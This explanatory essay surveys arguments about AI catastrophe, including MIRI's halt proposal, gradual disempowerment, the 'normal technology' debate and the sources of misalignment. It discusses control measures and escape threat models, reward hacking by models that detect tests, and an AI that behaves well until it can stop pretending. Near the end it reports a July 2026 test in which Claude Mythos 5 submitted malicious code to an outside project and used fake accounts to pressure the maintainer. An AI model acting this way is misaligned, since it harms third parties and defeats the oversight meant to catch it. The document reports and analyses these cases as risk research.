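The argument only works if each failure would be fatal by itself, and Carlsmith doubted this. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and mediocre researchers might solve an easy version of the problem. If the three requirements are independent and each missed requirement only halves the chance of survival, Soares's illustrative numbers give a 52.5% chance of survival instead of 22.5%.

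Long lists of routes to catastrophe can also mislead by making the total probability too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* is named after this problem. Three independent routes with a 20% chance each give a combined chance of 49%, while six give 74%. People who want a high number can keep adding routes, much as they could add premises to get a low one.

Soares accepts that the requirements are correlated, so multiplying separate chances of success would make survival look too unlikely. But he thinks the correlation mostly comes from how badly institutions handle hard problems, which could make them fail at several requirements at once. He and Yudkowsky also treat each failure as fatal because they think nobody could correct a superintelligence after deploying it. The disjunctive argument therefore depends on their claim that people would lose to a superintelligence.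 If people could survive a first failure and learn from it, a long list of possible failures would be much less alarming.

### Why they want a halt

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. It wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves. As an immediate step, it wants governments to create an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down the most advanced AI projects.

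*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another supplement to the book, describes what a ban might involve. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require developers to report runs above 10²² in advance. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a facility open to international inspectors. Countries that refused to join would lose access to such hardware.

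The draft also restricts research, because a breakthrough could let people build superintelligence with fewer chips. *Chapter 13*, a set of short answers on the book's website, concedes that monitoring can't last forever and suggests that making humans smarter could help them solve alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares think partial measures leave the main danger in place. If one careful company stops, its rivals can continue, and rules in the United States and a few allied countries wouldn't bind everyone else. MIRI also rejects plans to have unaligned AI do the alignment research, and it argues that a superintelligence sealed off well enough to be harmless would be useless. Waiting for clearer evidence is risky because nobody knows where the point of no return is.

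A halt would be difficult for similar reasons, since it has to work in every country that could build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that, according to the paper, would be technically sufficient if it started immediately. It also says that advances in AI would make the halt less effective, and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

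The same proposal points out that even a 10% chance of extinction would raise the question of what to do. A government that accepted that estimate could still want a halt, but it would have less reason to dismiss partial measures. If many possible futures are survivable, better testing or a few more years of alignment research could prevent disaster in some of the others.

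## The view that competition is enough without a rogue AI

MIRI's case depends on AI having goals that its developers didn't choose. Other researchers think people could lose control of their future even if every AI did what its owner asked. Companies and governments would hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals were doing the same, until people no longer had enough money or political influence to reverse course. Besides competition, this would take very capable AI and weak institutions, but no AI would have to turn against its owner.

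### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described one way this could happen, which he calls the production web. He later retold it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (2023). It goes roughly like this:

1. Competing software companies sell AI "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work.
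2. Companies that don't use the software fall behind. One supplier develops a version that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software.
3. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Workers leave with generous severance pay, and goods become very cheap.
4. Automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they close deals faster. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, utilities, freight and robotic manufacturing can supply everything the group needs, so it can keep running without the rest of the economy.
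5. Regulators can't follow what these companies are doing, and it is hard to win a legal case against a company that gives people cheap goods.
6. By the time people agree that the companies are harming them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch tells several versions to show that the details don't matter much. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business. Their economies boom, and stricter countries then have to relax their rules too or become less important.

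Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Likewise, if one company refused to automate, or the government shut it down, a rival would take its place. Critch therefore wants researchers to look for ways to reduce the competitive pressure, as well as to make each AI system safer.

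One reader objected that the post assumes companies always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may dislike the automated version. These obstacles would probably slow the process, which matters if people need time to respond, but they wouldn't obviously stop it.

The AIs in the story also don't all do quite what their owners ask. The companies pursue a vague mix of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. No owner wants the oxygen to run out, so by step 6 the software is clearly acting against its owners' wishes.

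### Harm that nobody in particular causes

Critch and Russell classify large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible. In some cases, criminals or governments use AI as a weapon. In others, a developer misjudges a product or ignores its side effects. The production web belongs to another category, "diffusion of responsibility", in which no single institution is mainly to blame.

A smaller example is an algorithm that predicts whether someone will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of those rejected turn to theft, and police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. The resulting arrests make the predictions look accurate. Nobody set out to trap these people, and the employers and police each have a plausible reason for using the algorithm.

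That example is fictional, but the 2010 "flash crash" was real. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. The crash shows that automated systems can cause serious harm together without any one of them going rogue. However, people reversed the damage, so it is weak evidence that such harm could be permanent.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes harms of this general kind as systemic risks. It lists competitive pressure separately, as an amplifier that makes every kind of AI risk worse. On that classification, competition drives the production web and is also a risk factor for takeover by a rogue AI.

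### Why states and markets have served people

The production web is a story whose details are easy to doubt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument about why economies and governments serve people at all.

Companies and governments tend to serve people's interests partly because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers, and the wages they pay turn workers into customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most people to obey the law without being forced. Even a dictator depends on security forces who might refuse to shoot. Some autocratic governments that wanted a productive workforce invested in education, which helped countries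 such as South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later.

AI could remove a government's need for its citizens. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would lose less by neglecting them, and one with automated police could ignore their protests. Similarly, an idea that destroyed the communities that believed in it has tended to die with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

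The closest real example is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or another resource instead of taxing its people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a version of this comparison by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who call the AI equivalent the "intelligence curse". *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That's wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. These two countries are better examples of what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

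Norway is a counterexample. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points out that it is a democracy and puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so institutions may need to be strong before the money arrives. *Position* makes a similar argument about AI, that governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

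Kulveit and colleagues would expect this remedy to solve the economic problem but make the political one more dangerous. If AI takes people's jobs and the government supports them by taxing AI, people have an income again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) mentions a formal model in which governments can redistribute income, regulate automation or repress their citizens. In the model, automation and repression are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile.

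Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the economy, the state and culture would keep each other in check. A company that profits from automation can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so weaken the rules and attitudes that might restrain it.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two kinds of existential catastrophe. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger could be modest, and a healthier society might have survived it.

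The smaller disruptions include AI-generated misinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Researchers usually treat these as social problems, separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh thinks this is a mistake, because such problems can make each other worse. For example, people who no longer trust their government or the news will find it harder to agree on a response to a financial crisis.

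Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it needn't involve a collapse. People could lose their influence while the economy grows quickly and public services work well. That makes the loss harder to notice than an accumulation of disasters, and harder to prove while it is happening.

### Which of the four conditions this route needs

This route requires capable AI, but individual systems don't have to be unaligned. It may even require broader capability than Carlsmith's argument does. His APS systems only have to excel at some powerful tasks, whereas people become economically unnecessary only if AI and robots can compete with them at almost everything.

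Competitive pressure is essential, and it affects both AI developers and the banks, armies and government departments that use AI. It would continue even if developers tested every product thoroughly before release.

The catastrophe also depends on slow governance, since governments that understood the problem early and agreed on limits could stop it. At the moment the law may even favour automation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers of human workers face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI has few equivalent costs. Their argument also suggests that a government that no longer needs its citizens may not want to catch up, which would be worse than a delay it could make up later.

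On this view, a catastrophe doesn't require any AI to have an open-ended goal. Each system could stop after approving one loan or negotiating one contract, but competition between companies would continue because each has to keep growing while its rivals do. Open-ended optimisation arguably still occurs across the whole economy, and no developer can remove it by redesigning a product.

### Would aligned AI warn its owners?

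The main objection is that if a company's AI really served its owners and could see that full automation would eventually leave them powerless or dead, it would tell them. Governments would get similar advice. A few large countries control most of the world's economy and have regulated companies over much smaller dangers, so they could presumably agree to stop this one. An AI that kept its owners happy while leading them towards disaster would be misaligned, and the solution would be better alignment.

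Defenders of this view reply that a warning doesn't help much if nobody can act on it alone. Suppose there are ten companies. Each company that fully automates gains 3, but the resulting loss of human control harms all ten companies by 0.5 each. A company is therefore 2.5 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each gains 3 and loses 5, so each ends up 2 worse off. An honest AI adviser would explain this to the board and might still recommend automating, unless the companies could make and enforce an agreement.

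AI advisers might also help to negotiate such an agreement. This seems most likely to work when the danger is close and obvious, because everyone has a strong reason to stop. Countries have so far avoided nuclear war but have handled climate change much less well, since it is slower and each country's contribution is small. Critch and Russell note that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with the rules.

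The objection is therefore strong against the final stage of the production web scenario, where people would have to watch their water and oxygen run out, but weaker against a slow loss of influence with no obvious moment to stop. Kulveit and colleagues, however, quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. That estimate seems too high, given how many people would have to keep giving up control after the danger became clear.

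The danger also depends heavily on how much keeping people in charge slows a company's growth. Suppose one company reinvests everything it earns and another spends 5% of its earnings on things people value. If they otherwise grow at the same rate, then by the time the first is 10,000 times its original size, the second is about 6,300 times its own, which still makes it a major company. But suppose the second company instead has to wait for human approval of its decisions, and this halves its growth rate. It will then be only 100 times its original size. Competition is much more dangerous if human control works like the second case, and nobody knows yet which case is more realistic.

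### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for treating people as onlookers. Both accounts include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would limit them, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers more recently went on strike partly to get rules on AI. Jedlička thinks workers who lose their jobs to AI may be better at organising than earlier ones, because many will be highly skilled professionals.

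He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over its AI companies. The "global and permanent" loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to happen in every country.

This is a fair criticism, but resistance doesn't always succeed. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance and automated security forces could prevent a revolution. They also think countries that limit AI could become weaker than countries that don't. If Jedlička is right, people are less likely to lose power gradually without resisting, but some of the alternatives are violent.

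*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about legal liability for AI agents, takes a more optimistic view of ordinary politics, arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A year earlier, Kulveit and colleagues had warned that voting could continue while politicians rely on AI to tell them what the law is and how to change it.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) gives a real example of automation weakening political control. An automated system sent debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove it wrong, which many couldn't do. The paper argues that the system also hid the harm from ministers, so the policy lasted longer than it would have if human officials had handled the complaints. But the scheme eventually led to a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry. People lost control of one policy and later regained it, which fits *How to Count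 AIs* at least as well.

### Workers' falling share of income

If AI were reducing the need for workers, they would probably receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income between July and September 2026, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

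The same measure was 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). It fell by 6.6 percentage points over 45 years and then by another 1.8 points in one year. The recent drop is fast, but one year is too short to establish a trend.

Most of the long decline in labour's share of income can't be due to modern AI, because it happened too early. GDN Online reports that weaker unions and globalisation are among the other causes. On a different official measure, the share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr, who dates the start of that decline to 2001. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the falling share largely came before the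 AI boom.

Workers can also get richer while their share of income falls. If the economy doubles in size while their share falls from 60% to 50%, their total pay still rises by two thirds. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it studied, workers' share was above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that reduced the share would raise pay. This result assumes competitive markets, and would be less reassuring if companies were using market power to keep prices high. Higher wages also wouldn't resolve the worry about relative disempowerment, since people can become richer while losing influence.

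Income is only a rough guide to influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's own share of the economy, how much money it spends without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions it makes. They also suggest measuring whether elections and other democratic processes still affect what governments do.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the loss of influence also has to be permanent, so even a large rise in automation wouldn't settle the question. Better evidence for the thesis would be a country where most voters wanted to reverse some use of AI and repeatedly failed because companies or the government no longer needed their cooperation. The thesis would look weaker if democracies kept restricting profitable uses of AI and their economies stayed competitive, or if governments that raised most of their revenue from AI still gave way to their voters.

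## The view that AI will spread slowly enough to be managed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to hand over decisions to AI slowly and to keep control along the way, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will hand over too many. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They think people can keep AI under control without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They describe this as the median outcome and don't put a probability on it.

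*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that "normal" is the wrong word for a technology that could eventually replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word more narrowly, to mean that people should treat AI as they have treated other powerful general-purpose technologies.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. An AI that can design a power station, for example, can't build one without money, land and permits.

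Narayanan and Kapoor describe a loss of control in two steps. AI systems first become capable enough to gain power, then use that power against people. MIRI doubts that anyone can prevent the first step for a superintelligence, so in its view the outcome depends on the system's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

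Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual comparison between a superintelligence and an unaided human. People today have much the same biology as their distant ancestors, but they can change the climate because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they compare AI alone with people using AI. Chess is an exception, because a computer's speed matters so much that a human partner adds almost nothing. They expect few real-world tasks to be like this. If they are wrong, people using AI could end up approving whatever it suggests.

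### Why adoption takes decades

A new technology affects the economy in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

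Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One reason was that it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in giving an early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

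The need for real-world testing also limits how fast AI can spread. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely put thousands of bad drivers on the road to learn from their crashes.

### How they treat the four conditions

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They expect companies to try AI on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them from the shop, its owner would switch it off and the developer would redesign it.

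This doesn't deal with an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. They consider such deception an engineering problem, because developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to look for signs of it. They would also rely on defences that work even if the system is misaligned:

- Audits check a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring alerts people when it behaves unexpectedly.
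- Fail-safes put it into a safe state when something goes wrong.
- Access limits give it only the data and tools it needs for its task.

Proponents of this view think alignment training is useful too, but they wouldn't depend on it. It is particularly weak against misuse, since an AI that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the user wants it for marketing or fraud. Email filters and secure browsers can still stop the fraud.

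Narayanan and Kapoor see competitive haste as an old problem with known remedies. American meatpackers, steamboat companies and clothing factories once neglected safety because other people bore most of the cost. Regulation made the companies pay that cost, and they stopped competing to cut corners. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has outlasted the more aggressive Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. Social media companies have a worse record, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be like self-driving cars and others to be like social media.

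They see less reason for a race between countries, because a country with lax rules suffers most of the resulting accidents itself. This argument applies better to a badly tested medical tool than to an agent that can copy itself across borders. They also leave out military AI, a large gap because fear of a rival's military is one of the main reasons a government might tolerate haste.

They agree that open-ended optimisation, or training an AI to maximise a single measure over a long period, often goes wrong. But they expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, so businesses won't want them and people will keep specifying tasks and supervising the work. They admit that companies will be tempted to let AI do bigger tasks from start to finish, which makes its work harder to check. Companies that leave engineering and research to agents are already doing this.

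Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments are slow, but argue that slow adoption would give governments time to catch up. Many existing rules on medicine, aviation and finance also apply whether or not a company uses AI. After the 2010 flash crash, for instance, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too fast.

### Why restrictions could increase the risk

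If superintelligence is the main danger, it makes sense to limit who can build powerful AI. Governments could require licences, restrict chip exports, or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor call these measures "nonproliferation" and think most of them would do more harm than good.

They worry most about concentration of power. If only a few companies had advanced AI, thousands of products would depend on the same models, and one flaw could expose them all. Something similar happened in the 2000s, when computer worms spread rapidly because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also know less about the models, and society would have few other defences if somebody stole one.

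Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks and recover from them. Governments could hire more technical experts, build early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and help defenders get good AI tools. These policies would be useful whether or not superintelligence is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their other proposals, such as encouraging open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

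In June 2026 they defended this approach in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly but thought its dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that a measure is extraordinary:

- It responds to harm that people expect, without evidence that the harm has happened.
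- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making laws, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these signs a measure has, the stronger the case for it needs to be. They don't object much to voluntary testing before release, which can give defenders time to prepare. But they think a serious attempt at nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones, and that governments would need more and more control as the technology spread. They compare this to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption, a technology that later became the basis of online banking.

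Nuclear inspectors can track enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no equivalent. MIRI would presumably answer that advanced chips are the equivalent. Inspecting chips could work for a while, but it would gradually become less effective as training got cheaper.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are only months behind the best ones. Restricting the best models would therefore delay public access to similar capabilities by a few months. That delay would help only if people used it to fix the software in hospitals and power grids or to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

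The June essay also explains that their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, not on slow adoption. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, without changing any organisation's workflow. In the past, software that searches automatically for security flaws has mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems.

Slow adoption could make misuse worse, because a hospital may need years to replace software that an attacker can exploit in an afternoon. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that many such organisations are at real risk, and they call governments' work on resilience so far "underwhelming". Their policy therefore requires governments to get much better at building resilience, which they have mostly neglected.

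Some people who take superintelligence seriously also support resilience. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls for it whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, and compares it to the network of standards, software and emergency teams that protects the internet. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to favor resilience, since it costs AI companies little. The same document asks for minimal extra regulation of most of today's AI.

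### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project is the research group that produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control is enough without alignment, that speculative risks deserve less attention, and that distant risks can wait.

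The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious institutions when they discuss adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group's scenario also depends mostly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, which could adopt AI quickly even if most businesses didn't.

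Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 post in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argued that access to AI is a poor measure of adoption, which depends on how much people use it and for what. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys seem to have measured different things, and neither shows that doctors are leaving decisions to AI.

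The dispute over how fast AI can spread is partly about whether it can learn from less data. The AI Futures Project argues that the two decades self-driving cars needed can't be a fundamental limit, because teenagers learn to drive in months. Future AI might learn at least as efficiently as a teenager. This argument works well for cars but less well for drug trials, where researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

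The group also defends the idea of superintelligence. It argues that an AI could be so much better than people at so many things that the difficulty of defining intelligence wouldn't matter. In the same way, a jumbo jet is clearly bigger than a person, even though it can be hard to say whether a long, thin snake is. The group sees no reason why the best humans should already be near the limit in forecasting and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human performance isn't fixed either, because people can improve by using new tools, including AI.

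The reply's strongest argument is about control. Filters and access limits work against ordinary criminals, but a determined foreign intelligence service can often get around them. Spy agencies have excellent computer security but still check whether their own staff are working for the enemy. A superintelligence would be at least as difficult an opponent as a foreign intelligence service, so its goals would matter. Defensive AI wouldn't help if it was misaligned too.

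The AI Futures Project also objects to giving speculative risks a lower priority. In early 2020, some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions. Being unsure whether a risk is zero isn't a reason to act as if it were. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend doing nothing, and their preference for policies that help in either case is a reasonable response to uncertainty. The choice is harder when a policy that helps with ordinary risks would make a superintelligence more dangerous.

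Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they felt the two sides were talking past each other. The AI Futures Project sees the main issue as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and expects this to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building and using powerful AI also requires things from outside the laboratory, which better technical design can't supply. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

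Two months later the two sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, that current AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. Their remaining disagreement about safety is mostly over whether outside controls will keep working as AI gets more capable.

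### Fast laboratories and a slow economy

By late 2026 more than a billion people used AI, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year before. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published that month in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, argued that people are adopting AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

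The billion users show that AI is easy to get, but not how much work it does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours involved it. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

Those numbers imply a gain of about 25% for each hour in which people use AI. If use rose from almost nothing to 20% of working hours over five years, with the same gain per hour, productivity would rise by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point a year. A yearly rise of 2.1% could therefore include a large contribution from AI or hardly any. But that rise is evidence against the idea that AI has already transformed the whole economy.

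Slow productivity growth in 2026 is weak evidence against the AI Futures Project, though, because both sides would expect it. The group agreed in the joint statement that AI would spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" arrives, which Asterisk defines as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they can do faster and more cheaply.

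Progress inside laboratories can be much faster, because they build the technology and need no one else's approval to use it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. Research won't necessarily speed up by the same factor. If a researcher spends half their time coding and the other half choosing experiments or waiting for computers to run them, AI that makes coding instant would at most double the speed of the work until something else improves.

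Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about jobs and growth depend on slow economic adoption. They say these claims would hold even if laboratory progress were arbitrarily fast, and the 2026 productivity figures are consistent with them.

Their claims about safety depend on a different assumption, that fast progress in a laboratory won't give an AI system dangerous power before people can respond. Slow adoption elsewhere helps only if the system needs the rest of society's cooperation to gain that power. An AI that could hack into other companies' computers wouldn't have to wait for those companies to become customers.

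### What would show that AI isn't normal

The clearest test of the normal-technology view is whether people develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if this happens, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for when strong AGI would be developed. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

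This test could come too late to help much with safety, since a system that capable might already be out of control. News of better models doesn't provide an earlier test, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that even a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. They take a similar view of benchmarks. Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and it had largely solved many by late 2026, but a high score on a coding test doesn't show that AI can replace a software engineer.

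Their arguments do suggest some things to watch for earlier:

- Companies or governments give AI control of consequential decisions before it has proved reliable on smaller ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the speed of adoption a key thing to track.
- Careless companies keep beating careful ones, even where accidents are easy to trace to the product.
- AI research keeps accelerating without new data or feedback from outside the laboratory.
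- AI clearly outperforms trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would do neither. Experiments have found AI more persuasive than people, but mostly where being persuaded costs little or nothing.
- An AI system gains money, computing power or access that nobody meant to give it, and people struggle to take it back.

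If an agent escaped and its developers knew but couldn't shut it down, that would be the most direct evidence against the claim that people can keep capability from turning into power. It would be much more serious than the past escapes from test environments, which show that the controls around agents are imperfect.

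## Are capable AI systems misaligned, and must they be for a catastrophe?

Keeping power away from AI systems matters most if they would misuse it. Whether they would depends on what they learned to pursue in training, which can go wrong in two main ways. Developers can reward the wrong thing, or reward the right thing and still get a system that learned to pursue something else.

### Two sources of misalignment

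A company that wants working software might reward an AI for passing automated tests, but the AI can earn the same reward by writing code that recognises the tests and gives the expected answers. The reward is then a *wrongly specified training signal*, as it was for the boat that circled around collecting points. *Why do models task game* reports that how likely the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro was to exploit a task in this way depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. Because the behaviour varied with these beliefs, it wasn't just a bad habit.

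The other source is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the feedback is correct but the system learns a goal that only happens to fit the training examples. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* describes a case from work by Rohin Shah and colleagues. A language model learned to work out algebraic expressions by asking the user for any missing values. When nothing was missing, it still asked a question before answering. Every training example had needed at least one question, so "always ask something first" fitted the examples as well as the intended rule did.

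In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a model learned to cheat even though the answers it trained on were correct. About half of the written reasoning that came with those answers mentioned test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, so the model may have picked up the aim of passing tests from the reasoning.

A developer can fix a bad signal by grading more carefully. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to fix because the grading is already correct. The developer has to think of situations where the intended goal and the learned one would lead to different behaviour, and train on those too.

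Svarc points out that Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralisation, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice. That doubt was reasonable when most of the evidence came from toy cases, but by late 2026 there was evidence from some of the most capable models.

### What Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet without being asked to. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such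 actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

In the worst one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so this wasn't the product customers use. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic still judged the conduct to be severe overreach and dishonesty.

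One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. It called the people it was targeting "personas" in its reasoning. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the researchers didn't yet know when the agent had understood its actions were real.

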